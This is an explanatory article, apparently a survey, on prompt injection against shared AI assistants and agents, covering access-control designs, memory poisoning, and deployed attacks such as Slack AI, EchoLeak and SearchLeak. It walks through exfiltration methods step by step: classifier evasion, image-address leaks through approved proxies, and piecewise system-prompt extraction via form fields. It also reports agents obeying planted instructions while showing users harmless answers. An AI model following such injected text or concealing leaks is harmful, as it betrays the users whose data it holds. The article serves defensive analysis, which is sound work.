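Suppose Alice has four documents and Charlie is another colleague. The table shows which documents the assistant may use when Alice writes a private note, replies to Bob, or replies to Bob with a copy to Charlie.

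| Document | Who may read it | Private note | Reply to Bob | Reply to Bob, copy to Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | Alice, Bob, Charlie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery plan | Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | No |
| Charlie's contract | Alice, Charlie | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue figures | Alice | Yes | No | No |

Adding a reader can only reduce the information the assistant may use. When Alice copies in Charlie, the assistant can no longer use the delivery plan, although Bob was allowed to see it. In both replies, the assistant can't follow Bob's hidden instruction to encode the revenue figure, because it has no access to that figure. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

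The rule would often leave out something Alice wants to tell Bob, so Bhatt and colleagues let her consent to an exception when she reviews each draft. If the assistant sends messages automatically, it has to exclude the document. The request for consent should name the document and its new reader. Approving the finished draft is not enough, because Alice would see only a date in May.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to *fine-tuning*, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own documents. Such a model can reveal what it learned in any later conversation, so only people allowed to read every training document may use it. A model trained on the price list and Charlie's contract could serve Alice and Charlie, but not Bob. Training on more documents usually reduces the number of people who may use the model. Microsoft uses a version of this approach in its Copilot Tuning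 product.

Participant-aware access control protects confidentiality only if the lists of readers are correct, and it doesn't stop Bob from influencing the reply. His instruction could still make the assistant use an odd phrase or choose a particular date, and he would then know from the reply that the injection had worked.

### Readable by everyone, written by anyone

Suppose Bob shares a document with Alice and Charlie that gives his own bank account number as a supplier's. The rule allows the document in the private note and in both replies, because all three people may read it. Bob benefits from sharing it widely, since a document with more permitted readers can enter more conversations. The list of permitted readers shows who may see the document, but not whether its contents are true. The helpdesk's shared knowledge base has the same problem if the company marks old tickets as readable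 by all customers.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with separate labels for confidentiality and integrity. In its example, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow the user's request exactly and still pay the attacker. With SPA, the model that plans Tuesday's task sees only a description of the stored invoice. When the plan uses the account number, the number's low-integrity label comes with it, and the system can refuse the payment.

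Girrens and Wang extended the AgentDojo benchmark to sequences of requests from one user. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. But in runs without attacks, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Most of this loss came from the checks blocking important actions determined by outside information. When a later request needed a stored result from an earlier one, the agent still retrieved it 89.9 per cent of the time with the checks on.

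Another option is to control who may write to the memory. Lin and colleagues call for authenticating the source of every entry and confirming that the source may add it. This would keep a stranger's web page from entering the memory as if the user had endorsed it. It wouldn't keep out A, who has a real account and permission to file a ticket. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the truth of a stored value as a separate question, to settle before anyone acts on it.

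For the helpdesk, a staff member could check each solution before it enters the shared knowledge base. VerificAgent, a system by Nguyen and colleagues that the survey describes, similarly has people review proposed memories before the system freezes them. The staff member could remove an obvious command or a suspicious link, but might miss a plausible error in a technical answer.

### What users gain from sharing

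Separate stores would avoid most of these problems, but each user's agent would have to learn everything for itself. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this disadvantage in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, shares general procedures between users and keeps each person's preferences private. For example, a shared procedure might tell a coding agent to check the naming convention before writing a function, while the convention itself comes from the current user's memory.

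The researchers compared ShareMem with the same system without sharing, using four models. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the models completed between 40.7 and 45.3 per cent of steps correctly without sharing, and sharing raised this by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points. The design of this test favoured sharing, because the researchers had removed each user's own experience of the website being tested. On VitaBench 2.0, which simulates delivery, shopping and travel services, sharing raised the average success rate from about 22.4 to 24.2 per cent. On the coding benchmark MemoryCode, it raised the average score from 67.3 to 68.6 out of 100.

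Access to the user's own preferences mattered far more. With Qwen 3.6-27B, it raised the success rate on VitaBench from 6.96 to 26.93 per cent, before any sharing of experience. A service with a separate store for each user could keep all of this benefit.

Hu and colleagues also tested a version that shared everything, including other users' preferences, with labels that identified their source and marked them as hints without authority. Its average success was lower than ShareMem's with all four models, on both VitaBench and MemoryCode. With Gemma 4-26B, the MemoryCode score was 57.63 for ShareMem, 56.24 without sharing and 50.05 when everything was shared. The extra text seems to have interfered even though the labels were correct and nobody was attacking.

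A company could apply this to the helpdesk by sharing the steps that fix a common fault and keeping each customer's settings and history in a separate store. A could still influence B through the shared steps, because A may have shaped their text. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helps most when a user's agent has little relevant experience of its own. The customers who gain most are therefore likely to be new ones, who have few records that could contradict a bad procedure.

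## Failures and rules in deployed systems

An attacker who plants text in someone else's prompt usually can't see the answer, and the one-way helpdesk relies on this. But security researchers have repeatedly found products with a similar arrangement that still leaked information to the attacker, because the software around the model loaded an image or displayed a link.

To display an image, a browser requests the file from the server named in the image's address. If an injection makes the model include an image from the attacker's server, the attacker learns from the request that the injection worked, which is only one bit of information. The attacker can also have the model write private data into the address, and the server's log then records that data.

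### A public message and a private key

Slack AI answers questions about a company's Slack messages. In August 2024 it searched the user's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those the user had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how one member could use this to steal another's secrets.

In the demonstration, a developer keeps an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a private channel. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search puts both messages into one prompt. The model answers with a fake error message and a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's server and contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker. The answer cites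 only the developer's message, and the attacker's post does not appear on the first page of search results.

Slack's permissions worked correctly, because the developer was allowed to read both messages. PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that one video showed information from a public channel, which every member may search. Slack's reply explains why the attacker's message was searchable, but the danger came from combining that message with a private one and letting the model write a link.

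PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack deployed a patch on 20 August. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as very limited and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attack required an account in the same workspace and a victim who asked a suitable question and then clicked a link. But someone with such an account could probably have rehearsed it by storing a dummy key and asking Slack AI about it.

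### An email from outside the company

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but anyone who can email an employee is a producer of its input. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security used a single email to extract data from Copilot. Fortune (2025) reported this as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

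The email first had to get past a classifier that looks for injections. The researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient without mentioning an AI, and the classifier let them through. Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers made the email very long, with sections on many ordinary office topics, and repeated the instructions in each section. Search software often splits long texts into pieces and gives each piece its own embedding, so an email like this can match many different questions.

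Once the email was in the prompt, the model received the attacker's instructions to find the most sensitive information there and put it in the address of an image. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but not those written in an alternative notation. The last obstacle was the page's *content security policy*, a list of the servers from which the browser may load images. Microsoft Teams was on the list, and one Teams address would fetch any other address passed to it, so the browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

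Ravia calls the underlying flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The rule that David C repeated would have prevented it, because a model that had read a stranger's email would have lost access to everything the stranger couldn't open. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, similarly proposes isolating parts of the prompt by scope, along with better filters and a sandbox for the output.

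GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the flaw's public record, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without customers installing anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for vulnerability severity.

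### A filter that ran too late

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second attack on Copilot, disclosed in June 2026 as CVE-2026-42824, which used another server on the approved list. The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's search page with a request written into the address. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, tools that block suspicious links didn't stop it. When the victim clicked, Copilot treated the request as the victim's own.

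The request was for Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image's address. Some services put login codes there, so a subject line alone can be valuable. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such image into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the safeguard ran.

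The approved list allowed images from Bing, which has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address. Bing's server fetched the attacker's "picture", and its request included the email title. Ravia's post had published the approved list a year earlier, and Bing was already on it. Blocking one address that forwards requests does little if another server on the list also forwards them.

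Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers needed to do nothing, and that it knew of no exploitation. It does not describe the fix. Varonis recommends cleaning the output when the browser displays it and checking approved lists for servers that fetch user-supplied addresses.

Researchers found more such flaws later in the year. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's memory. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on three related attacks known as ReLeak, each of which began with an email that the victim never had to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click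 attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

The team that found ReLeak had also found EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made".

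### Fixed replies and a free field

Some designers avoid leaks by not letting the model write replies. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes a test of an administrative assistant that worked this way. The model sorted each request into a category, such as adding a user or searching for a device, and copied the details into a form. The chat then showed a fixed message asking the user to check the form. If the request didn't fit a category, the user got a general help message.

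The testers asked the assistant to add a user and to put an encoded piece of its hidden instructions in the email field. The chat showed the usual message, but the email field contained the encoded text. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers requested one piece after another until they had all the instructions. The search field leaked in the same way.

Here the attacker was the logged-in user, and nobody else's data came out. The example matters for the one-way helpdesk because the form was an output that the designers had not treated as one. A short list of fixed replies limits a leak to a few bits, but a field with 100 characters, each one of 64 symbols, can carry

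100 × log₂ 64 = 600 bits.

If the helpdesk's model writes a short title for each ticket and A can see that title on the ticket page, A has a similar channel even though the summary is hidden.

### A harmless answer and a hidden request

An agent with network access can send data out without help from a browser. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a small test system. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its task was always to summarise a web page. The software automatically added the page's text to the prompt, including the description for search engines and other parts that visitors don't see. An instruction in those hidden parts told the agent to send an API key from its prompt to the attacker's server.

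The eBay researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page. They loaded the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent. In 95 per cent of those 423 runs, the user saw a harmless answer. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

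Sending the key in pieces made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the whole key and in 185 of 240 when it had to split it. But the first request revealed the key in only 26.3 per cent of the split runs, compared with 96.7 per cent of the whole-key runs. Lan and colleagues report 15.8 per cent for the first three requests in the split runs, which can't be right, because the first three include the first.

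The conditions favoured the attacker because the key was in plain view in the prompt, the system's own instructions were minimal, and the model was small. A current product would probably leak much less often. The result about harmless answers is more broadly useful, because a company that tests an agent only by reading its answers would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

| Case | Producer | Intended receiver | Outbound channel | Fix |
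|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Any member of the workspace | The member who asks a question | Link that the victim clicks | Slack's patch |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who can email an employee | The employee | Image, fetched through Teams | Microsoft's change to its service |
| CVE-2026-42824 | Anyone who can send an employee a link | The employee | Image, fetched through Bing | Microsoft's change to its service |
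| Praetorian's test | The logged-in user | The same user, who should see only ordinary form entries | Form field | Field validation, recommended by Praetorian |
| Lan and colleagues' test | Whoever controls text on a web page | The user who wants a summary | The agent's own network request | Limits on destinations, tested by the researchers |

### Restricting images and links

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. For example, training a model to ignore strangers' instructions is probabilistic, while code that blocks the display of any image from outside the company is deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed.

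A deterministic guarantee covers only the cases the code handles. EchoLeak got past a link filter because the filter didn't recognise every notation the browser would display, and SearchLeak got past a safeguard that ran too late. A simpler and safer rule is that the software never loads an image from an address the model wrote. It can still show pictures chosen by ordinary code, such as the company's logo.

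Links are harder to remove, because users often want them. The model could refer to its sources by number and let the software insert the original addresses, which would stop the model from adding private data to a link. But one of the sources could still be a malicious page, and if a user clicked its link, the page's owner would learn that someone had received the answer. If the attacker controlled several sources, the choice of which to show could also carry a little information.

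Chat programs can leak private data through a link that nobody clicks. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that Slack, Discord and similar systems fetch each posted link to show a preview with a title and picture. If a chatbot posts a link to an attacker's server with private data in the address, this fetch sends the data to the attacker. An application that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages, but the data still leaks if someone clicks the link.

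### Limiting where tools can send data

Lan and colleagues compared eight defences with an undefended agent, using 30 runs for each. The attacker put the instruction in the page's body and asked for the whole key at once.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Instructions never to obey web content | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| Both of the above | 17 |
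| List of approved domains | 0 |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 |

The list of approved domains worked because ordinary code checked every request, whatever the model tried to do. The researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so the result confirms that the code ran correctly, but the test did not cover attackers who find a way through an approved domain.

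The other zeros are weaker evidence. The block on suspicious addresses rejected any address whose path contained the word "collect". The attacker's address contained that word in the paper's examples, but a real attacker could choose another.

The filter for random-looking strings calculates the entropy of each value in an outgoing request,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the value's characters that are c. It blocks values longer than 10 characters if H is above 4. The 20-character key that the paper uses as an example has an entropy of about 3.85, so the filter would let it through. A string of 16 characters or fewer can never exceed 4, because its entropy is at most log₂ 16. The reported leak rate was zero because the agent made no attempts in those 30 runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active. But the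 filter checks requests after the model has written them, and nothing in its description would let the model know about it. The difference therefore needs another explanation, and the zero shouldn't count in favour of the filter.

An attacker can also use an approved domain. Lan and colleagues warn about hacked websites and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Large shared services pose a similar problem. Copilot's list approved every SharePoint site, and any Microsoft customer can have one. An early version of EchoLeak used the attacker's own SharePoint site, although the victim first had to accept an invitation to it. A list that names individual sites is safer than one that approves a whole service.

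The restriction also has to cover every program the agent can run. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a way around the sandbox meant to contain a Microsoft agent. A malicious skill could read commands from an attacker's server and send back emails, files and chat history, so the attacker could have adapted each command to the last result.

Even with a perfect list of allowed destinations, data can leak through the tools that the agent needs for its work. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories, where an attacker can read whatever it publishes. Microsoft also points out that an outsider who can tell whether the agent used a tool learns one bit of information. A list of destinations is harder to apply to a browsing agent, which must be able to visit sites that nobody approved in advance.

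Some companies ask the user to approve each risky action. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This works best when the user can see what will be sent and to whom. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can judge a technical request presented as a routine connection check, and asking about every request would make an agent tedious to use. Labels that follow the data suit this problem better, because they show when a request depends on a stranger's text, even if each piece of the secret looks harmless.

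### Validating what the model writes

Praetorian recommends checking every field the model fills in. An email field should accept only a valid email address, and a search field should reject long encoded strings. These checks would have stopped the testers' first attempt, because the encoded text was not an email address.

A valid email address can still contain a message. The part before the @ sign can be up to 64 characters long, so an attacker could ask for a piece of the prompt there, followed by an ordinary domain. Checking whether the address exists would make this harder, but that isn't always possible for a new user.

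For a form that only copies details from the request, the company could accept only values that appear word for word in what the user typed. The user would then learn almost nothing new from the form. This stricter test would sometimes reject useful corrections, such as a completed date or a properly formatted telephone number. It also wouldn't work for a ticket title or any other field the model has to write. For those fields, it is safer to use a fixed list of options or to show the field only to staff.

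Praetorian also suggests using a second model to check for leaks and putting markers around the user's text. Markers made no difference in Lan and colleagues' test, and a second model can also make mistakes. Praetorian's advice to keep secrets out of the system prompt is more dependable, because a leaked prompt then reveals little of value. Similarly, limiting which documents the model can retrieve reduces what can leak through any outbound channel.

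### What Microsoft counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft's rules for rating AI flaws depend largely on who is affected. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) excluded manipulated responses that only the attacker would see. It gave a higher severity rating to responses that other users saw directly, or that someone used to make decisions affecting those users. NVIDIA drew the same distinction in its post that month.

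Under Microsoft's current rules, an injection is Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without interaction from the victim. It is Important if the victim has to click. The rules also mention attacks that only influence the output, but give them neither rating. A separate entry covers extracting another user's input to the model, which is Important if the input is confidential.

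Microsoft treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. It rated CVE-2026-42824 Critical even though the victim had to click a link. The flaw scored only 6.5 on CVSS, where the required click lowers the score, so neither rating is a simple measure of danger.

The exclusions are clearest in the rules for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws. Microsoft's contest for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 offered awards of up to $30,000, but only for flaws rated Critical or Important. Its list of submissions that typically earn nothing included injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, and answers that are merely inaccurate or offensive. Microsoft's bounty for its consumer Copilot also excludes injections that affect only the attacker.

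GitHub applies a similar rule to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. It does not reward reports that show only that untrusted text can influence the output, but it may reward those that show data crossing from one tenant or repository to another.

Microsoft's rules explicitly exclude extracting a system prompt, so Praetorian's finding would not count as a vulnerability under them. This fits the advice to assume that users can read the prompt. The exclusion makes less sense when a developer has put a password in the prompt, although putting it there is the more serious mistake.

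How the rules treat influence matters more for the one-way helpdesk. A's ticket could make the model write a misleading summary that the staff member acts on, without any data leaving the company. The 2023 rules would have rated this as more severe because the summary affects someone else's decision. Under the current rules, it is clearly Critical or Important only if the attacker gains data or a privileged action from it. A company that copies the current rules could ignore the main risk that its one-way arrangement leaves open.

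The rules also leave a gap for channels that only confirm that an injection worked. Under a strict reading of them, an image that loads from the attacker's server but carries no stolen data might get a low rating. But the attacker learns from the request which injection worked, and SearchLeak shows how several modest flaws can combine into a serious one. Developers have good reason to fix such a channel even if it would earn no bounty.

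### The attacks that nobody reports

Published cases come from researchers who succeeded, because a team that finds no flaw in an assistant usually has nothing to report and no bounty to collect. These cases don't show how many attempts failed, so EchoLeak could have worked on the first try or after thousands of failures. Microsoft says that indirect prompt injection is among the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it, but that is a share of reports, not of attempts.

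These cases also don't show how many systems are safe. Researchers who publish five attacks might have tested five products and broken all of them, or tested 500 and broken 1 per cent. Copilot may appear often in the published record because it is weak, but it is also widely used, connected to valuable data and covered by a bounty. An assistant with no published attacks may have resisted years of testing, or nobody may have examined it.

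Experiments can record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Lan and colleagues' 88.1 per cent has a known denominator, although it applies to one small model under conditions that helped the attacker. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest collected more than 370,000 prompts from over 800 participants, including unsuccessful attempts. But the participants were trying to break a system that the organisers had built for the contest, so its success rate can't be used to estimate the rate at a company's helpdesk.

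Statements that nobody exploited a flaw need similar care. Microsoft's carry some weight because it runs Copilot on its own servers and can search their records. But the attacks were hard to notice. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to cite it, Slack AI left the attacker's message out of its citations, and the image requests went to servers that Microsoft had approved. Several of the companies that found the flaws also sell protection against them, so they have a reason to stress the danger. The accounts of how the attacks worked are still convincing, because the discoverers described each step and the vendors changed their products.

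## Cases where the attacker only needs to sway the reader

A job applicant who plants an instruction in a résumé wants an interview, and the employer decides who gets one after reading the model's assessment. The applicant doesn't need to see that assessment. The one-way arrangement would hide it from the applicant, but the applicant's text would still influence the employer.

An author who wants a paper accepted is in the same position, and so is an intruder who wants a security team to ignore an alert. The system can't cut off this influence, because its job is to tell the receiver something about what the producer wrote. The attacker also tends to learn the outcome eventually. A job applicant, for example, finds out whether they got an interview.

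### A claim or a command in a résumé

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. One applicant added a sentence that contained no new qualification. It either claimed that the applicant was exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rate the applicant above everyone else.

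When all ten applicants had five years of experience, the claim raised the applicant by an average of 4.2 places on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the command by 4.1. The claim was less effective on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, where it improved the applicant's rank in only 7.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 59.7 per cent for the command.

Baxi and colleagues then gave half the applicants ten years of experience, twice as much as the rest. On DeepSeek, a less experienced applicant rose 3.0 places on average with the claim and 6.5 with the command. The five less experienced applicants in a pool of ten can have an average rank of 8 at worst, so those who used the command had an average rank of 1.5 or better, usually ahead of the more experienced applicants.

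The benefit shrank as more applicants cheated, because the cheaters were competing for the same top places. On DeepSeek, the benefit almost disappeared once about 80 per cent of applicants cheated. An honest applicant is probably at a disadvantage by then.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models that judged each résumé separately and had to answer "shortlist" or "reject". The planted text claimed that a manager had already chosen the applicant, that the missing requirements had been waived, or that related experience was good enough at this stage. Without protection, three of the four models often complied.

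Roy and colleagues report that warnings and markings around the résumé can reduce compliance from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent, but the effect depended on the model. A warning that the résumé was not a source of instructions was alone enough to stop every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied considerably less when the software also replaced the spaces in the résumé with a special symbol, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still complied. The attackers did not adapt their text to the defences, so a determined applicant might succeed more often.

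### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers, mostly in computer science, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reproduces the report, and Schneier quotes its count of papers in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Nature then independently found 18 such papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Their authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

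Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 preprints on arXiv with prompts hidden in white text or tiny type. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline for the whole review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because an author could add a hidden prompt for the reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

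Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, since a trap needs only a harmless marker and these instructions consistently favoured the author.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, set such a trap. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that they hid instructions in the submitted papers that would subtly influence any review written with a language model. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the trap exposed hundreds of reviewers, and the conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, over breaches of its policy. A dishonest author wouldn't need to read the reviews, as the organisers did to find their marker. The organisers' success also confirms that text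 hidden in a paper reaches the models that real reviewers use.

Several experiments have measured how much such text changes a model's verdict. In Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues' *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), models scored 200 documents on seven criteria, each from 0 to 5, and the total determined the decision. The researchers hid 15 kinds of attack in white type on the last page. On Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, the best attacks raised the total by about 14 points out of 35. Among open models, attacks reversed up to 86.26 per cent of decisions. GPT-5's scores hardly changed. Size alone did not explain the difference, because Gemma 3 27B was very vulnerable while the similarly sized Qwen3 30B mostly resisted.

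*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using a custom font to hide an instruction to the model. A person looking at the page saw an ordinary phrase such as "copyright information", while software that extracted the text got the instruction. The attack raised the scores of a substantial share of low-scoring papers to 8 or more out of 10, though some model families resisted it much better than others.

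How the reviewer uses the model also matters. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism. But Lin tested this only informally, and a tool that produces a complete review with a score gives the author more to influence.

An author can also raise the score without hiding anything. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author has a model rewrite the paper once. AI reviewers give the rewritten version higher scores, and current conference rules allow the practice. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) calls the gains from this method limited. It also describes a method by Kaneko that repeatedly rewords the abstract, using an AI reviewer's scores as feedback, and takes more than 2,000 model calls per paper. An author can use either method in private before submitting.

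Good presentation can help reviewers judge a sound paper fairly, so higher scores after rewriting are not always a fault. The clearer failures involve claims that the evidence does not support. *When AI reviews science* (2026) gives the example of a flawed proof with a triumphant conclusion, which can succeed because AI reviewers tend to give the conclusion too much weight. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) warns that authors who write for such reviewers could gain more from sounding confident than from better evidence.

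### Evidence written by the suspect

Investigators who examine a seized computer may be reading material that the suspect prepared for them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a language model helps with this work. The suspect plants the injected text before the seizure and normally never sees the analysis.

Breitinger and colleagues distinguish a false claim, which can mislead a person or a model, from an instruction, which only the model is likely to follow. They then planted visible notes on disk images and had an agent running on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, examine the images.

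One disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note, presented as the output of an image classifier, that identified the animals as triceratops. It also contained an instruction to disregard the earlier label. When the examiner asked whether the disk had any pictures classified as rhinoceroses, the model answered no and cited the note. The model couldn't check the photographs because the forensic software passed it every file as text. Once the researchers gave it access to the images, it pointed out that the note contradicted them. This change helped only one of the two models they tried it on.

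In another test, a note made the agent save a false report of disk corruption on the examiner's computer. In a third, the agent contacted an outside address, which could have warned the suspect. The model had considered that the note might be an attack but complied anyway. Blocking file and network access would have prevented these two actions but not the wrong answer about the photographs.

Each demonstration was a single run, so the study gives no success rate. In further tests, the attack often failed because the agent never opened the note, and it worked less often on larger models. A suspect who knows which commercial product the investigators use could improve the attack's chances by practising on a copy, since every customer gets the same built-in prompts.

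### Changing a refund without changing the task

Most tests of prompt injection plant instructions that give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that leave the agent doing its assigned task but change the result. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The amount in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so the attack changes only the amount.

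Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A buyer claiming a refund, for example, may describe the damage but may not set the refund. If the buyer lies about the damage, they call that misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

The attacker in these tests could not see the user's exact request or watch the agent's reasoning. For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that used up to six routes to the same harmful result. The table shows the attacks' average success rate across five models. The last column gives the results with DRIFT's isolator, a filter that tries to find and remove injected text before the agent reads it.

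| What the text tries to change | Example from the refund case | Success with no defence (%) | Success with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | An order to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| The expected consequences | A smaller refund will make the buyer's bank reverse the payment | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| The available options | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0 | 3.9 |
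| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6 | 12.1 |

The filter was good at catching orders but much worse with statements about the facts or the meaning of a figure. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined more closely, it completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of the orders but only 26 to 34 per cent of the statements. The gap remained when the researchers reworded all the attacks to make them harder to detect.

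Limiting the agent's tools helped little. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 per cent, because the attacks mostly used tools that the task needed. CaMeL, which was set to accept values such as a refund amount only from trusted fields, reduced it to 1.3 per cent. But with CaMeL the agents completed only 13.3 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3 per cent without a defence.

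These tests always gave the agent a trusted way to settle the question, such as the order record, but an employer judging a résumé often has no such source to check.

### Why there may be nothing to detect

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to remove injected commands from text before the main model reads it. One of their examples is a résumé that contains an instruction to call the applicant the best fit for the job. The filter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. Its design assumes that an injection contains an imperative sentence, which the filter can recognise as irrelevant to the task.

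When applicants had equal experience, a claim that one was exceptionally well qualified worked as well on DeepSeek-V3.2 as a command, even though the claim contains no instruction. A filter can't just delete such claims, because résumés consist largely of favourable statements about the applicant.

False claims often fail, too. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which comments saying that the code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, a fake expert endorsement lowered a paper's score from Gemma 3 27B by almost 4 points. A claim may be more persuasive when the model has little other information to judge by, as with ten equally experienced applicants.

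Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the property that these systems lack, which they call *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the material to judge and J(q, d) the model's decision. Let δ be added text that has no bearing on the correct answer. The decision has judgment integrity if

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such δ,

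where d ⊕ δ is the material with the text added. Noninterference would require the same decision even if the applicant's whole résumé changed, which would make screening pointless. Judgment integrity requires only that irrelevant parts have no effect. Ordinary code can enforce noninterference by keeping a document away from the model, but it can't tell which sentences in the document are irrelevant. That takes the same kind of judgement that the attacker is trying to corrupt.

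Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL fully protects the choice of actions and the movement of data, but not judgment at all. A model can write a biased review without making a forbidden tool call. Even judgment integrity probably wouldn't cover a plausible lie about work experience on a résumé, because a perfect reader who saw only the résumé would believe it too.

### Thacker's argument and its exception

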